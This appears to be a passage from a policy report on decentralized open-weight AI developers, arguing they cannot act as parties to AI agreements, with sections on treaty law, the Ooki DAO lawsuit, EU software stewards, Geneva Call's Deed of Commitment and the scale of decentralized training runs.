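# Decentralized open-source AI developers and agreements they cannot sign

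## Open models, the people who change them, and AI agreements

Decentralized open-source AI developers are people who train or alter AI models in public without belonging to any organisation that could represent them all. They include hobbyists who work under pseudonyms, students, employees in their spare time, and loose groups that meet on chat servers. Governments and companies have not included them in AI agreements so far. States have made promises to other states, and companies to governments and the public. Whether such agreements can still work depends partly on what people outside them can do, which depends in turn on how AI models circulate.

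Open models circulate widely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, at more than 200,000. GitHub, where programmers share code, held nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier.

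### What publishing a model's weights allows

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This repeats over trillions of pieces of text. The finished weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, are stored in ordinary computer files, and the code that runs them is usually public. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can therefore run or alter the model without asking the organisation that trained it.

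Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. They can see what customers ask, close an account, correct a fault or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights can do none of this for the copies that others download.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open-source", which overstates how open they are. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended this transparency requirement to AI. Many "open" releases fall short of it because the developer withholds the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and retrain it with the weights, which is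 why the weights matter most to anyone trying to limit what people do with a model.

Özcan and colleagues also write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can delete its own download page and ask others to do the same, but copies remain on private disks, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Legal terms do little to change this. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. That is a single case, and a licence may well restrain a firm with assets and a reputation to lose, but it is much less likely to restrain someone whose name and country the developer does not know.

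Openness also has an advantage for agreements. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, two AI governance researchers writing in The Wire China in 2026, point out that researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets a standard. American inspectors can examine a Chinese open-weight model without access to a Chinese data centre, and Chinese inspectors can do the same with an American one. However, they can test only the published version, not one that someone has altered and kept private.

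### From base-model developer to user

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model R1 in January 2025, and R1's later history shows how control of a model passes from one party to another. DeepSeek was the base-model developer, the organisation that trains a model from scratch and alone decides whether to publish its weights. While only DeepSeek held the weights, it could also test the model, add safeguards or shelve it. After publication, it had no more power over other people's copies than anyone else had.

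The next link is the host, a service that stores models for download or runs them for users. Hugging Face, which carries R1, can remove a model's page, make visitors identify themselves or accept terms before they download, and count the downloads. A host that runs models on its own machines can do more, because it handles each request and can refuse it. Hosts are fairly few and easy to find, but blocking one does not stop models from spreading through it. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies, according to Loke and Casper in The Wire China.

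In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that Chinese censorship restricts, and published the result as R1 1776. DeepSeek's licence allowed this, and Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's help. Perplexity used fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples to shift its weights towards the behaviour in those examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a modifier can use it to remove those refusals. Perplexity is a registered company with known executives, but a person with a rented machine can also fine-tune one of the several smaller models that DeepSeek published alongside R1.

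People who modify a model can weaken its safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users did this while fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Someone could therefore break a rule about dangerous models without knowing it.

The user comes last and decides what the model is used for. A user who runs a downloaded model on a home computer may be the only person who sees the requests and answers. One person can hold several of these roles at once, and any user with the weights and some skill can become a modifier within hours.

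Programmers call what Perplexity did a fork, which is an independent copy of a project that continues under other people's control. Forking is a common way to settle disputes in open-source software. Contributors who dislike a decision take the code and carry on elsewhere. With open-weight models they can take the weights as well, so a project's rules do not bind the people who leave it.

Governments that want to single out the most powerful models often count arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text:

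total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on ten million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than a million times less. A compute threshold can therefore identify base-model developers, but it will miss nearly every modifier if it counts only the computation that the modifier adds.

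### Treaties, declarations and voluntary commitments

Agreements on AI come in several legal forms. The most binding is the treaty, which the Vienna Convention of 1969 defines as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty. It places obligations on states, and their residents will normally notice it only through the domestic laws and policies that carry it out.

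In a political declaration, governments announce shared aims without taking on legal duties. A government that ignores one risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of other governments' goodwill. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 ended with a declaration that had 64 signatories, not including the United States and the United Kingdom. It endorsed open-source AI for the public but, as Özcan and colleagues observe, did not deal separately with the most advanced models.

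A company's voluntary commitment is a promise about its own conduct, typically a published framework for testing models before release, and its strength depends on its wording. Meta published such a framework and later released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against it. This broke no promise because the framework did not commit Meta to publishing results. Without a common standard, one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after minimal testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act.

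### The US-China meetings of 2026

Most of the leading base-model developers, open and closed, are in the United States and China, so any serious limit on AI would need both countries. Their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced no AI treaty, only political understandings, most of them known from fact sheets, briefings and interviews.

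The May meeting came closest to the subject of scattered developers. American media reported three AI topics on its agenda: unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government had confirmed the list when Loke and Casper described it in The Wire China. The term "non-state actors" also covers criminal gangs and terrorist groups as well as lone programmers, and most people who modify models do not misuse them. Trump said afterwards that the two leaders had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The firmer outcome was procedural, with China's foreign ministry announcing that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S.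 agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Officials held the first round of talks shortly before the September summit, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). On the day of the talks, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

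The White House did not define an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments could use such a channel to share news of an attack by someone using a modified open-weight model, but it would not oblige either of them to prevent one. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

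The phrase "minimum guardrails" came out of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented it as an agreement, but Trump described it more loosely to the broadcaster NBC. He said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that "we didn't get into the definition".

The same day, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose regulation that stifled AI. Reports differ on his wording. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposes "any form of robust regulation". In Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposes "globalist regulation". The first wording would cover strict rules of any origin, and the second mainly international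 ones. The second is at least plausible, because Kratsios had attacked a "globalist scheme of control" in September. Under either wording, the US government did not support a binding global regime.

The most specific result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope first as "any military decisions" and then, much more narrowly, as the launch of a "major military operation". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit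 in Miami.

No reported outcome of the three meetings sets a rule for open-weight models, and neither government has shown much interest in stopping their publication. The American AI Action Plan endorses open models as a source of innovation, and China treats them as part of its industrial strategy. Loke and Casper, writing in The Wire China, see common ground in these positions. They suggest starting with a technical working group rather than a treaty. The group could later draft shared standards for high-risk open-weight models.

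Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody under their jurisdiction may publish a model that gives practical help with breaking into computer networks. American officials could contact OpenAI and Google, which both publish open-weight models, and Chinese officials could summon DeepSeek. Each of these companies has an address, lawyers and something to lose. But a modifier known only by a username may have already downloaded one of their models and spent a weekend fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, and may live in neither country. It is unclear who would tell that person about the limit or what would make them comply.

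## What it takes to be a party to an agreement

Someone who modifies AI models alone, under a username, could not join a treaty between the United States and China. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the rules for other treaties, defines a party as a state that has agreed to a treaty which has taken effect for it. Every state has the capacity to conclude treaties. Under the Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can act for a state because of their office, and anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state authorises that person to act for it.

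The Convention calls a state outside a treaty a "third State". Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third State without its consent, and under Article 35 the third State must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can also bind third States if it becomes customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. This usually takes years of consistent practice, and no rule about publishing AI models has a comparable record.

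Even the rules on third States do not cover the modifier, who is not a state. A treaty could apply to such a person only through a government's domestic laws. How far a state is responsible for what private people do is a separate question of international law.

Companies cannot join treaties either, but they do make promises about AI, so this report needs a wider definition of a party than the Convention's. Here, a party is an actor that has consented to an agreement and that others can hold to it.

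### Four capacities

An actor needs four capacities to be a party in this sense. Others must be able to identify it, both when it makes the promise and when they later check whether it kept the promise. Someone must be entitled to consent for it. For a group, this is a principal, a person or body with authority to decide and promise on the members' behalf. The actor must be able to make its members comply, for example by giving them orders, withholding money or access, or expelling them. And it must be answerable for a breach, which means having something to lose, such as money, a licence, customers or a good name.

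An actor can have some of these capacities without the others. A programmer who has published under the same pseudonym for ten years is easy to recognise online but may be impossible to sue. A professional association may have an elected president and a large bank account but little control over how its members work.

The capacities also help to distinguish actors that refuse to sign from actors that cannot. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration of February 2025, although both could have. Other governments can negotiate with a country that refuses by changing the text, offering something in return or applying pressure, and a later government may decide to sign. Nobody can negotiate like this with several thousand people who swap modified models on chat servers. Even if most of them favoured a limit, they could not commit the group to it, so a government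 that offered "the open-source community" a concession could not secure anything in return.

Some actors could sign an agreement if it were open to them. A rebel army usually has a commander who could make a promise and give the orders to carry it out, but most treaties admit only states. A different kind of document can solve that problem, but it helps much less when a group has no one to sign it.

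### Four kinds of actor

Sixteen AI companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

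The French company Mistral AI, which publishes the weights of many of its models, was one of the original sixteen signatories, so open publication does not prevent a developer from signing. DeepSeek was not among them, although its chief executive could also have signed on its behalf. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties, so a company that breaks them mainly risks its reputation, unless a government has put the same duty into law. A signature covers only the company's own conduct, not that of the people who download its models.

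A software foundation is a registered organisation, usually a non-profit, that supports open-source projects. It may own a project's name, pay for its servers and employ a few staff, while volunteers and company employees write most of the code. Its board can promise that the foundation will not release certain software, but has no authority to promise what the volunteers will do elsewhere.

In decentralized training, many independent contributors link their computers over the internet to train one model. Some of these networks issue digital tokens that people can buy and sell, and let the holders vote on the network's rules. Holders can vote to approve a promise, but those who voted against it may not feel bound by it. The network's software can enforce some rules automatically, such as by refusing to pay a contributor whose computer breaks them, but it cannot stop a contributor who already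 has the model's weights from using them elsewhere.

| Actor | Can others identify it? | Can anyone consent for it? | Can it make members comply? | Is it answerable for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that joined the Seoul commitments | Yes, it is a registered firm | Yes, its executives | Yes for employees, no for people who download its models | Mainly through its reputation |
| Software foundation | Yes, it is a registered organisation | Yes for the foundation, no for its volunteers | Partly: it controls official releases, but contributors can fork the project | Yes, though often with modest assets |
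| Decentralized training network run by token holders | The network usually, many of its members not | Partly, through a vote | Partly: it can withhold payment or exclude a computer | Uncertain, and dependent on what a court can reach |
| One pseudonymous modifier | Only as a username | Yes, for one person | Yes, there is nobody else to control | Hardly, unless someone uncovers the person's identity |

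As the table shows, a lone modifier can make a promise and has complete control over whether to keep it. But other people cannot check who made the promise or do much about a breach, since the modifier can switch to a new username. The promise would also cover only one of many people with the same files. A large community has a different problem, because no member can consent for the rest.

### The Ooki DAO case

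An American court has dealt with a group much like the token-run network, though in finance rather than AI. The group, Ooki DAO, was a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Members of a DAO govern shared software and money by voting with tokens, often without giving their names. The votes take place on a blockchain, a public ledger kept on many computers. Ooki's software let users bet on cryptocurrency prices, partly with borrowed money.

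A company called bZeroX ran the same software until August 2021, when its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed the DAO the administrator keys, which let whoever controls them change the code, pause trading and move users' funds. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of derivatives markets, the founders believed this would put the software out of regulators' reach. In September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement with the founders, who paid $250,000 according to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site. It sued the DAO at the same time.

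The CFTC first had to deliver the legal papers. Ooki had no physical address, and the agency could find nobody authorised to accept them, so it submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in Ooki's discussion forum. Four outside groups objected, including the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm. They argued that a DAO is a technology rather than an organisation, and that the CFTC should have found and served individual token holders.

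Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these arguments in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). California law recognises a group as an "unincorporated association" if its members share a common purpose and act under a common name, and if fairness requires the law to treat them as one body. Orrick found that Ooki's token holders shared the purpose of governing the DAO. They had accepted a role in it by holding tokens, which they could have sold or given away if they did not want the role. Even holders who never voted seemed to belong to the association. Orrick reasoned that fairness required treating the holders as one body because the trading software was operating without the registration that federal law required and "someone must be responsible".

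Orrick also had good evidence that the papers had arrived. Ooki's Twitter account mentioned the lawsuit, and forum users discussed it and held a preliminary vote on how to respond. As an extra precaution, Orrick had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner personally, because they still held tokens.

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki, so in June 2023 Orrick ruled against it by default, accepting the CFTC's factual allegations without a trial. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) treats the DAO as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act because the Act's definition includes associations. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, banned Ooki from trading, and ordered it to take down its website. The court's *Judgment* (2023) extended the takedown duty to any web host or domain registrar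 in the United States that received notice of the order. Officials could easily find these businesses, unlike the token holders.

The practical effects were more modest than the "sweeping victory" the CFTC claimed in the *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023). The news report *CFTC Wins Lawsuit Against Ooki DAO* (2023) notes that Ooki blocked American users after the agency sued. But the law firm Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out that people with technical skill could still reach the trading code on the blockchain without the website. The firm also doubts that the CFTC could collect the money. An unverified website put the DAO's treasury at more than $3 million, but the people who held the keys to it probably lived outside the United States and were unlikely to hand it over.

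It remained unclear whether individual members owed the penalty. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) says they are most likely "jointly and severally liable", which would let the CFTC demand the whole sum from any one of them. In 2022, Orrick wrote that it was not clear that the CFTC could make token holders pay individually. Lawyers quoted in DL News' *Feds grab win against Ooki DAO* said that the court had never decided the point and that a default judgment does not set a binding precedent. The research survey *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) lists how a court would impose such liability as an unsolved problem.

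Orrick described Ooki's absence as a strategic decision. Kramer Levin thought a collective action problem was more likely. Whoever came forward would have had to pay for a defence that benefited everyone. They would also have admitted to being a token holder, which might have made them the target for the full penalty. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* gave a similar explanation. If they are right, the threat of a penalty gave every member a reason not to represent the group, which is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to negotiate with such a group later.

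Orrick mentioned an earlier case, brought by the games company Niantic, in which the same court accepted that hackers who distributed altered versions of Niantic's apps could form an unincorporated association. A group that publishes altered AI models under a shared name might well meet the same legal test in California. Strangers who each modify the same model separately probably would not, because they have no common name and no common purpose beyond using the same files.

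### Software stewards in European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is a gentler way to make someone responsible for open-source software. It places security duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects that are not under their responsibility, and merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market. These exceptions protect volunteers, but they left a gap because many commercial products depend on free software that no manufacturer sells.

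The Act partly filled this gap by creating a new legal category, the "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained and systematic support for developing specific open-source products intended for commercial use, and that ensures those products remain viable. Some software foundations fit this description, as do some companies that develop and publish open-source software without selling it.

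Under Article 24 of the Act, the European Union requires stewards to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Stewards must show authorities the documentation on a reasoned request and cooperate in reducing risks. A steward that helps develop a product must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

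Manufacturers that break the Act's rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. Stewards face no administrative fines, as the European Commission confirms in its guidance, though authorities can order them to correct a failure. As first printed, this exemption did not cover the paragraph of the Act that sets the highest fines, which apply to failures to report vulnerabilities, among other things. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to that paragraph.

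A foundation becomes a steward by doing the work that the Act describes, whether or not it agrees to the role, and it can leave the role only by changing what it does. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a guide for stewards called the *Stewards Playbook*. Because stewards are exempt from fines, a foundation has less reason to hide or withdraw its support than Ooki's token holders had to stay out of court. The exemption also gives authorities less leverage over a steward that does its job badly.

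The steward is responsible only for its own work. The Act requires it to encourage good practice among contributors, but not to guarantee their behaviour. A project has no steward unless a legal person supports it, so the category would exclude most individuals and informal groups that modify AI models. The Act is also a cybersecurity law and sets no limits on AI models' capabilities. A similar category for AI could give governments someone to contact about a large, well-supported project, but it would not help them reach someone modifying a model alone.

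### Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment

Armed groups have made international promises without becoming parties to treaties. Only states can join the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, although rebel forces have laid many mines. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, wrote a Deed of Commitment for groups that the convention excludes. A group's leaders sign the deed, Geneva Call and the government of the Canton of Geneva countersign it, and the canton keeps it.

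A group that signs the landmine deed gives up using, making and transferring anti-personnel mines, and agrees to help clear them. Its leaders promise to give commanders and fighters the necessary orders and to discipline those who disobey. The group also accepts monitoring by Geneva Call, including field visits, and Geneva Call may publicise a breach. Signing does not change the group's legal status, which matters to governments that fear giving rebels recognition. Later deeds cover the protection of children, sexual violence and health care.

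About fifty armed groups have signed the landmine deed, and fewer have signed each of the later ones. Geneva Call reports that signatories have destroyed thousands of stockpiled mines, which is good evidence that some groups acted on their promise. It does not show how much the deed changed their behavior, because groups already willing to give up mines were probably the most likely to sign. Much of the information on compliance also comes from the groups' own reports.

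Promises about recruitment have been harder to keep. The People's Protection Units, a Kurdish force in Syria, signed the deed on protecting children in 2014 and soon released 149 children. A year later, Human Rights Watch reported that the force was still taking in recruits under 18, even though it had ranks, officers and training camps, and its leaders had publicly promised to stop.

The deed depends on a chain of command. A leader signs and gives an order, and fighters obey partly because they expect punishment for disobeying. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes enter it, can reject a contribution or close a contributor's account, but they cannot order anyone to stop working on a copy. Armed groups can also split, and a breakaway faction may ignore the deed, but it will need its own weapons, supplies and usually territory. A contributor who leaves an AI project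 needs only the model's files and a computer to run them on.

Armed groups also have reasons to sign that modifiers mostly lack. Many want to govern territory or take part in peace talks, and a humanitarian promise can improve their standing with foreign governments and the people they hope to rule. Some AI developers care about their reputations, and a public deed might suit a small group that works under a stable name. But it would bind only the people who signed it, so anyone else could keep modifying the same models.

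## How decentralized open AI development is

About two dozen organisations train most of the open-weight models in wide use. Far more people modify those models, and they are much harder to count. A few projects fall in between, with strangers pooling their computers over the internet to train a new model. Whether a government could find anyone to negotiate with depends on which group it wants to reach.

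### The organisations that train base models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models released since ChatGPT and groups their developers by headquarters location. Of the 24 organisations it lists, 13 are Chinese, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent. Nine are American, including Meta, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI. The two European ones are Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and also trains some small ones.

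Downloads are even more concentrated. The tracked models had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, and nearly 70 percent went to two families, Alibaba's Qwen (942 million) and Meta's Llama (476 million). Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Automated tests that fetch a model on every run inflate the count, and a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one download.

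The ranking is different on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models on many hosts. In January 2026, DeepSeek accounted for 31 percent of the text processed by the most-used open models there and Xiaomi for 27 percent, although Xiaomi had released its model only the month before. So a new developer can become important within weeks, but Xiaomi is a large company and no harder to find than Alibaba.

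Lambert and Brand chose models that shape the field, so their list leaves out many minor developers. A small team can also train a large model if someone gives it the computing power. In August 2026 Marin, which has ten full-time staff according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), began training a model with 535 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. The model uses only 23 billion of its weights for any one token, so training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is about a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

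Marin publishes its code, data and training logs as it works, and anyone can follow the training run on a public dashboard. It is much more open than most open-weight models, but it is not decentralized, because one organisation, Open Athena, runs the project and could sign an agreement about it.

### The people who modify them

Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, over a hundred times as many as Lambert and Brand track. Modified versions and copies converted to another file format probably make up much of the difference.

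People who upload a modified model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names its parent. Lambert and Brand used these tags to measure which base models people prefer to modify. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and a parent on their list, and they left out format conversions. Spam still distorted the figures for June 2024.

In February 2026, 69 percent of that month's new derivatives had a Qwen model as their parent and 11 percent had a Llama model. The tag identifies the parent but not what the modifier changed, so these figures cannot show how many derivatives have lost their safeguards. They also exclude every version uploaded without a tag or never uploaded.

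About three quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, many of which a hobbyist can run and fine-tune on one good graphics card. By May 2026 the most downloaded model in Lambert and Brand's rankings was a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, at 207 million downloads. DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights, had 25 million. Models of R1's size need data-centre hardware, which modifiers can pay to rent. An agreement that covered only the most capable models would therefore concern far fewer modifiers than one that covered all models, though nobody knows how many.

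Developers who modify open models depend on a few suppliers but switch quickly. Mistral's models were the base for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, and Qwen's rose from 1 percent to 69 percent in about two years. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models, many of these developers would probably move to the next best model family.

### How separate sites train one model

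Training a base model normally takes thousands of chips in one building, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In the simplest arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the training text. All the copies then exchange proposed changes to the weights before any takes the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion weights this way over home internet connections, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

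Low-communication training gets round this by making the exchanges rarer and smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model that participants trained in this way over ordinary internet connections. Each round had five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
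3. The site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its update, with one number for each weight.
4. The site compresses the update. For the largest tables of weights, it takes blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them coarsely. It saves what it left out and adds it to a later update.
5. The sites exchange their compressed updates, average them and subtract the average from the shared weights. All of them now hold the same model again, and the next round begins.

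An uncompressed block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. The compressed version has 64 numbers, each needing 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. That makes 896 bits, or 146 times less. Since the sites also share updates once every 30 steps instead of after every step, each one sends about 4,400 times less data in total. The exchange took 70 seconds per round on average, so the chips spent about 94 percent of their time computing.

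This method makes training less efficient because the copies of the model at different sites drift apart, and averaging them does not fully correct this. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run in one data centre to produce an equally good model.

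Each site must also have enough memory to hold the whole model. Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Few hobbyists could afford that for long.

The company Pluralis Research avoids this requirement by splitting the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divided a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven consecutive stages. A computer with the first stage processes a piece of text and sends the result to a computer with the second, and so on to the last. Corrections then travel back along the same route. Several computers hold each stage and average part of their weights from time to time. Most contributors used consumer graphics cards, and the run reached 63 percent of the efficiency of a data centre.

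Pluralis splits its model into seven stages and each contributor has only one, so a contributor cannot leave with a complete copy. Pluralis's own machines regularly saved the stages to cloud storage, so the company could presumably assemble the whole model.

Fine-tuning can be easier to spread across separate computers than base training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The computers generating the attempts need little contact with each other. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method on more than 800 machines to retrain a published model with 32 billion weights. Kryś, Sharma and Egan note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that the resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seems to have performed worse than the original, but they are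 unsure whether the decentralized method was the cause.

### Whether decentralized training can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized base-training runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This was about 1,000 times less than the largest runs by leading companies, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But decentralized runs had been growing about 20 times larger each year since 2020, against about five times for the leading companies. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year, and the time needed to close it would be:

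years = ln(1000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) = 6.91 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI estimates that the gap would take five and a half years to close, rather than five. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a starting gap of 2,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold gives 5.5 years. The growth rates matter much more. If decentralized runs grew tenfold a year instead of twentyfold, the gap would only halve each year and take about ten years to close.

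Epoch AI does not expect the trend to last that long. It considers very large training runs over the internet technically feasible but doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough computers. The leading companies have little reason to join them because they can build their own, more efficient data centres. In December 2025 the largest active network, run by the start-up Covenant AI, was about 300 times slower than the biggest AI data centres.

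Two older networks suggest how large such projects might grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A training network of that speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This is only a loose guide because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, simulating proteins is very different from training AI models. Bitcoin, whose participants earn money for running machines, has attracted about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would buy an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a leading model in 2025.

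Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that growth at the current rate could last three to six years. The time estimate looks too long, because at 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. Catching up in five years would require runs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times larger than those of 2025, far more than the comparisons support.

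These runs would still matter if they fell short of the leading companies. Epoch AI expects them to produce capable models moderately behind the frontier, and warns that rules that rely on spotting large data centres would miss these runs.

### The runs of 2026

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This is within the range that Epoch AI had given for December 2025 and about a thousandth of its estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the Import AI newsletter, judged that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

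| Run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, no more than 20 per round |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines and some of Pluralis's own |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | One company, using 48 rented chips |
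| Marin 535B, for comparison | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | One foundation |

The FLOP figures in the table use the six-operations rule. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B came after Covenant-72B, but neither used nearly as much computing. Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest run of its kind, referring to its number of weights. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, before opening it to outsiders. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, describes a demonstration of a still larger model, with 176 billion weights, on four linked machines. Such tests suggest that the method works for big models, but a model needs far more training to be useful.

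### One owner with many sites, or many owners

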